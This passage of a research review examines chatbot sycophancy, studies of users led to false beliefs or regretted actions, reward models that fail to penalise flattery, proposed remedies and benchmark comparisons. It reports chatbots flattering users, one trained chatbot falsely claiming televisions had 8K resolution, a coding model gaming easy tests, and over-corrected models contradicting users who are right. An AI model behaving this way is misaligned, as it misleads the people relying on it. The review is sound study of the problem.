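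The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or sent accusing messages because of it. In another 0.018%, a user seemed to have taken an action that went against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told Claude that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The true rates may well be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

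### How users rated these conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in the concerning conversations with the rate in all rated conversations.

| What was at stake | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
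|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The columns describe different conversations, so they can't show whether the same people liked an answer at first and regretted it after acting on it, although the pattern is what one would expect if they did. The researchers also counted expressions of regret as signs that harm had happened, so conversations in the bottom two rows of the last column were bound to include unhappy users. Those low ratings show that people who regret something tend to click thumbs-down, but not how many people who clicked thumbs-up would later have regrets.

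The top row is more worrying because people who seemed to have adopted a false belief were still more satisfied than average, and most expressed no regret. Waiting for users to complain, or asking them later whether they were happy with the answer, would miss these cases, because the users still believed what the chatbot had told them.

The team then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, for example by asking the chatbot to make a personal decision, and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model of the same size, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose the one it rated best. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often its choice was disempowering. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the covariance between a high reward and this kind of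 answer was close to zero, so training on the reward would leave the behaviour roughly as common as before. Training on users' thumbs ratings alone might well make it more common.

That result comes from prompts the team chose because they tended to draw out disempowering answers, so it doesn't show what the preference model does with typical prompts. The grader was also inconsistent. It sometimes passed only one of two answers that gave identical advice, because that answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

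### What the labels and ratings cannot show

A classifier that reads a conversation has access only to what the user and the chatbot wrote. If Claude calls someone's partner abusive, the classifier can flag this as a confident judgement about a person Claude has never met, but it can't determine whether the partner is abusive. It also can't determine whether a user who reports being stalked is right, and some such reports are true.

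Small error rates also matter when the behaviour is rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would give a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% the study reports for beliefs. When the researchers compared the classifier's grades with human labels, over 95% were within one level of the human grade, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers say that their figures are not precise estimates.

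The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation, which may contain a hundred messages. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, either. Someone who comes to a chatbot for reassurance may be easier to please than someone with a broken program, whatever the chatbot says. The researchers found the same pattern of ratings within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

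In the same data, concerning conversations became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months and also appeared within the riskiest subject areas. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

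Following people over time would answer some of these questions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found clear long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. This doesn't show that sustained use is harmful, but a developer who cites satisfied users as proof that a chatbot improves their lives would have to explain why the trials found no clear benefit.

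### Whether it is paternalistic to overrule what users say they want

All of this evidence depends on someone other than the user judging what would have been good for the user, and there are good reasons to be wary of such judgments. Many people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot want sympathy and may already know what they did wrong. A good friend would not answer every complaint with an impartial review of the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the part of a person that thinks ahead as the real one, but someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos may disagree.

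The standards researchers use are also open to dispute. In one of the four imagined conflicts, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's 14-year-old daughter an expensive ring and a designer purse, and the girl's mother is furious because her own presents look cheap in comparison. Reddit users decided that the woman was in the wrong. Plenty of people would disagree, and a chatbot that sided with her would not necessarily be flattering her. The forum has its own customs, and its users may not represent the general public. Cheng and colleagues say that their result for the Reddit posts holds when crowdworkers judge the posts instead, but they also accept that their findings probably reflect American norms.

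Sharma, McCain and colleagues share part of the concern about paternalism. They argue that people have to discover their own values, so a chatbot that replaces a user's judgement with its own disempowers the user, even if it is meant to help. By that standard, a chatbot that lectured users on how to treat their partners would be no better than one that always agreed with them. The researchers don't regard deference as a problem in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors, and they accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to hand over decisions.

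The objection is weakest on matters of fact. A user who is told that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon can decide whether to use the line anyway, while answer A makes that choice for them without their knowledge. Similarly, when a user describes a quarrel, a chatbot can be sympathetic and still mention how the other person may have seen things, which the user is free to ignore.

A user's wish for support also carries more weight if they know they are getting it. The participants in Hedrih's report who saw flattering chatbots as unbiased had not knowingly chosen flattery. A chatbot could ask whether someone wants comfort or an honest opinion, and if they pick comfort, developers have good reason to respect that choice. People in a crisis may be an exception, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues say that their safety should come before their empowerment.

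Leaving the chatbot as it is would not be neutral either, because its developer has already shaped how it answers, partly by rewarding what earlier users and raters liked. When the chatbot agrees with a user, that agreement is a result of the developer's choices, whether or not the user would have chosen it.

Some time after a conversation, researchers could show each user the answer they received, an alternative, and any relevant facts learned since, and ask which answer the user would rather have had. This could let researchers avoid imposing their own standards, and could also supply ratings for training. In the Great Wall example, it would distinguish the person who gave a school talk from the person who was writing a fairy tale and still prefers answer A. It works less well for a quarrel, where the relevant fact is often what the other person thought, which only that person can supply.

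## Changing the target: remedies and what they cost

Developers would learn more from asking users later which answer they would have preferred than they do from a thumbs-up. But waiting is slow, and some users never learn the relevant facts. Developers and researchers have tried several quicker ways to bring the reward closer to what users wanted.

### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them. A chatbot advises a user, the user makes a decision, and a language model predicts the outcome. A judge rates the advice only after that prediction.

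Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can earn reward by making that guess too optimistic. In this method, the simulator does not read the conversation, so the chatbot's words can't make the predicted result more favorable. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

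They tested the method mainly on shopping. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the features and prices of the three products. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the user, the simulator and the judge.

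When the judge rated advice immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction ratings and utility both rose when the judge instead rated advice after the simulated outcome.

The team then recruited 200 people and gave each of them one of two versions of a small Llama chatbot. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

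| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two versions' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either version. But people who used the version trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

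The trial has some limits. A language model, rather than real people, supplied the ratings that trained both versions. The researchers also assigned participants their requirement, and participants didn't spend their own money. The benefit outside shopping was smaller. On a standard measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the chatbot scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

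Shopping also suits the method because a table of product features shows whether a purchase was a mistake. For the school talk, the simulator would have to draw on the fact that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon, and predict that someone in the class would know it. If it failed to do either, it would predict a successful talk, and answer A would still earn the higher reward. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with several stages and complicated causes will need more elaborate simulations.

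### Subtracting the bias towards agreement

If a developer knows that a reward favours agreement, it can subtract a penalty. Shapira and colleagues calculated how large the penalty should be but did not test one. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried something similar. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a larger model as it processes text. Their probe read a reward model and gave each answer a sycophancy score S, and they replaced the reward R with

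R − λS

They trained the probe on answers labelled sycophantic or not sycophantic. They set λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

In the test, a chatbot commented on each of 300 poems three times: with no hint of the user's opinion, after the user claimed to like the poem, and after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment after each claim was more positive than the neutral one. The measure was the difference in how often this happened between the two claims. This gap would be zero for a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that always followed it. Choosing the best of up to 32 comments by the original reward widened the gap, while choosing by the corrected reward narrowed it.

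This shows that the user's opinion had less influence on the comments, but not that the comments were fairer. A chatbot that praised every poem equally would have no gap. Choosing among 32 answers is also a mild test, because reinforcement learning gives a chatbot many more chances to find flattering wording that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman cite evidence that probes can be brittle, and they did not measure whether the penalty weakened other abilities.

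Other fixes have worked on only some kinds of questions. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues trained models on examples where the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language technology, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also tried to train sycophancy out of three small models with better examples. About 15% of the 4,803 training examples were firm replies to prompts that invite sycophancy. In their test, a user states an opinion and the model chooses an answer. The share of choices that did not follow the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6% for a Llama model, and by less than 2 percentage points for the other two. The Llama model's score on 164 programming problems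 fell from 43% to 32%.

A penalty also needs a way to recognise agreement, which can be hard when the agreement is only implied. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) quotes a chatbot that researchers had trained to sound warm. Asked whether the Apollo Moon landings were authentic, the chatbot replied that there were "lots of differing opinions". A user who doubts the landings will find support in that reply, even though it contains no false statement and doesn't explicitly agree with anyone.

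An answer about the Great Wall could mislead readers with a true statement, such as "People have long said that you can see it from the Moon." To catch this, a detector has to know the facts and predict what a reader will conclude. A detector strict enough to catch such answers may also penalize fair descriptions of real disagreements.

### Checking correctness and applying written principles

When a program can check an answer, a developer doesn't need anyone's preference. But the check has to be thorough, because Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass easy tests without its code becoming much more correct.

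The 11 tests that Shi and colleagues ran suggest that such checks stop working on open-ended replies. A program could mark the maths, code, trivia and multiple-choice questions, but the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether open-ended replies were safe, empathetic or medically sound.

A developer can also write down what makes an answer good and have a language model grade answers by those principles. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Liang and colleagues describe it, a language model comments on answers and helps improve them, and its judgements are used to train a reward model. The constitution is the list of principles the model applies. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar public document.

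A written principle can correct a mistake raters make. A grader told to put truth before agreement should choose answer B about the Great Wall, even though most raters chose A. Publishing the principles also lets people outside the company dispute them.

But the grader must still apply the principles well. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate replies for empathy, then had language models pick the more empathetic of two replies to the same question. GPT-4o agreed with the people 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both were less reliable when the replies differed only subtly. These cases matter most for sycophancy because a chatbot in training will drift towards answers that the grader fails to catch, as in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

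Neither a program nor a grader can supply facts missing from the conversation, such as what a user's partner really did. A program can check that an answer is correct, but not whether the user understood it. A grader can identify a confusing explanation, but it can't determine whether this particular user was confused.

### Rewarding long-term satisfaction

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could catch advice that pleases people at first but disappoints them within weeks, such as a recommendation for the wrong television.

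Long-term satisfaction, like return visits, is hard to trace to any one answer, so it is better suited to comparing whole versions of a chatbot. If a new version changed average satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial with about 1,600 users in each group would detect the change roughly 80% of the time.

A more serious objection is that people can stay satisfied for bad reasons. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well on return visits. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues' data, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief from Claude gave above-average ratings. Someone who depends on a chatbot may also return every day and report being satisfied, especially if they see less of the friends who might have disagreed with it. Their return visits and satisfaction ratings would look the same as those of someone the chatbot helps.

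To tell these cases apart, a developer would need evidence other than satisfaction. It could ask volunteers how often they see friends, for example, or randomly assign some of them to a version that encourages breaks and compare how the two groups are doing months later. OpenAI does not appear to have published a trial that used long-term satisfaction as a training reward. Most tests are also too short to help. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests chatbots as emotional companions in single sessions, and acknowledges that this limits what it can measure about deep trust.

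### Telling the chatbot not to agree

The easiest remedy is to give the chatbot an instruction. Khaleej Times' *Friendly AI chatbots more prone to errors, new study finds* (2026) suggests that users write, "Don't automatically agree with me. Evaluate my input, question assumptions, point out flaws." Developers can put something similar in the system prompt. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy above agreement raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, although users liked that version less.

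Instructions don't always work well. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model with eight system prompts, including one that warned against sycophancy. Even with the best prompt for each, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and the Llama model 77%. The questions came from a collection on politics, philosophy and language research, so agreeing with the user was often not a factual error. Both models are also older and smaller than current leading ones.

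Prompts about tone had unpredictable side effects, so a developer needs to test each prompt on each model. An instruction to be warm in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised the Llama model's score on maths problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt encouraged it to reason. But it lowered that model's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm only about emotional matters avoided most of the drop in its maths and trivia scores.

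A user can add an instruction only if they know they might need one. Someone who is sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has no reason to request criticism when asking for a line about it.

### Contradicting people who are right

All of these remedies can make a chatbot disagree too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users each state a belief and 900 are right. A chatbot corrects 60 of the 100 who are wrong and wrongly contradicts 1% of those who are right, or 9 people. After training against sycophancy, it corrects 80 of the 100 but wrongly contradicts 5% of those who are right, or 45 people. It now corrects 20 more users who are wrong but contradicts 36 more who are right. A sycophancy test that included only mistaken users would show only the improvement.

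Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the agreement that raters reward is deserved, so a better test includes each question twice, once with a user who is right and once with a user who is wrong. A test using Papadatos and Freedman's poems can't distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, because a user who likes a poem is neither right nor wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a related drawback. Sycophancy had fallen markedly, but discouraging or dismissive replies had become slightly more common. A chatbot that lists only the faults of a promising but unfinished idea may leave the user worse off.

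### The complaints about GPT-5

This drawback became public in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the less validating GPT-5. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It also made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*.

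The complaints don't show that GPT-5 gave worse advice. People may have missed the flattery, but they may also have missed a style that made it easier to discuss something painful, which is reasonable to want. If developers can make a chatbot warmer without making it less accurate, users lost nothing through OpenAI's response.

### Whether a warmer chatbot makes more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether developers can do this. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. *Nature* published a revised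 version in April 2026 with a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm version |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

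Accounts of the study give different figures for the increase in errors: 10 to 30 percentage points in the paper's abstract, "10 and 30 per cent" in the Oxford Internet Institute's statement, and 60% in The Indian Express. On plain questions, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original models' rate. The abstract's range is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models in the harder conditions.

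To check whether any retraining would raise errors in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. The warm versions' shorter replies explained little of the difference. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training it in also lowered accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

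Shi and colleagues dispute this explanation. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones. In one Llama model, both versions lowered the score on common falsehoods by 9 points. The original replies also lowered its maths score by 14 points, while the warm ones raised it by 2. The researchers conclude that the main cause was training on casual conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

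This is a good reason not to blame warmth for every error in the first study, but it doesn't explain why the cold versions didn't get worse. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold test on larger models, and their smallest model was the only one that lost general knowledge after warm training. The two studies also used different amounts of data.

Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth can make a model less honest. They trained the same three models on examples that better matched the test questions, which removed most of the general damage. They then tested whether each model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. With warm replies throughout, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With a tone that suited each subject, it fell by 8 points in one, rose by 20 in another and fell by 6 in the third. The test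 has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but uniform warmth gave the worst result in every model.

The team also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest about its beliefs. The team considers this result preliminary because it comes from one training run on one model. *CompanionBench* describes a similar problem in companion chatbots, whose most common failure was offering warmth in place of substance.

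Warmth probably reduces accuracy when developers apply it everywhere, especially when a user is mistaken or upset, but none of these studies shows that the loss is unavoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training than they did, and that users may rarely ask a factual question and disclose their feelings in the same message.

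### How sycophantic chatbots are now

Published sycophancy scores vary widely. The benchmark site Wizwand lists what appear to be OpenAI's own results in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* and results from a public test in *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which users of seven models kept insisting on the same falsehood, such as that a square has five sides.

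| Test | Scores (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's stored prompts | GPT-4o 14.5; GPT-5 5.2; GPT-5 with extra reasoning 4 |
| SYCON-Bench, 100 cases | Gemini 3 Flash 68; GPT-5.2 53; GPT-4o 34; Llama 4 Scout 16 |
| One falsehood, repeated | 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending on the model |
| Shi and colleagues' opinion questions, best prompt | GPT-4o-mini 89%; Llama 3.1 8B 77% |

The first two rows show changes in opposite directions. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's measure, but the later GPT-5.2 was more sycophantic than GPT-4o on SYCON-Bench. With 100 cases for each model, a gap of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests use different prompts and different versions of GPT-5, so both results could be correct.

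The study of repeated falsehoods suggests that the best models hardly ever give in on simple facts. The worst models gave in about 150 times as often, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim. A test that asks each question only once can miss this.

*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a different scale, scoring models from 1 to 10 with an automated tool called Petri. The score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so a middling score could mean frequent mild flattery or rare serious flattery, and it cannot be converted into a percentage. On this scale, Opus 4.7 was about as sycophantic as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably less so than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. However, Anthropic's expert testers found that Opus 4.7 tended to agree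 when users pushed back.

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are most useful for comparing models that the same company tested in the same way. Each company chooses its own prompts, definition of sycophancy and grading method. It may also have trained its models on similar prompts, which would make its test easier for them than for a competitor's models.

These scores do not cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to sycophancy tests, since a model can correct a stranger about the shape of a square and still agree with someone who has confided in it for months.
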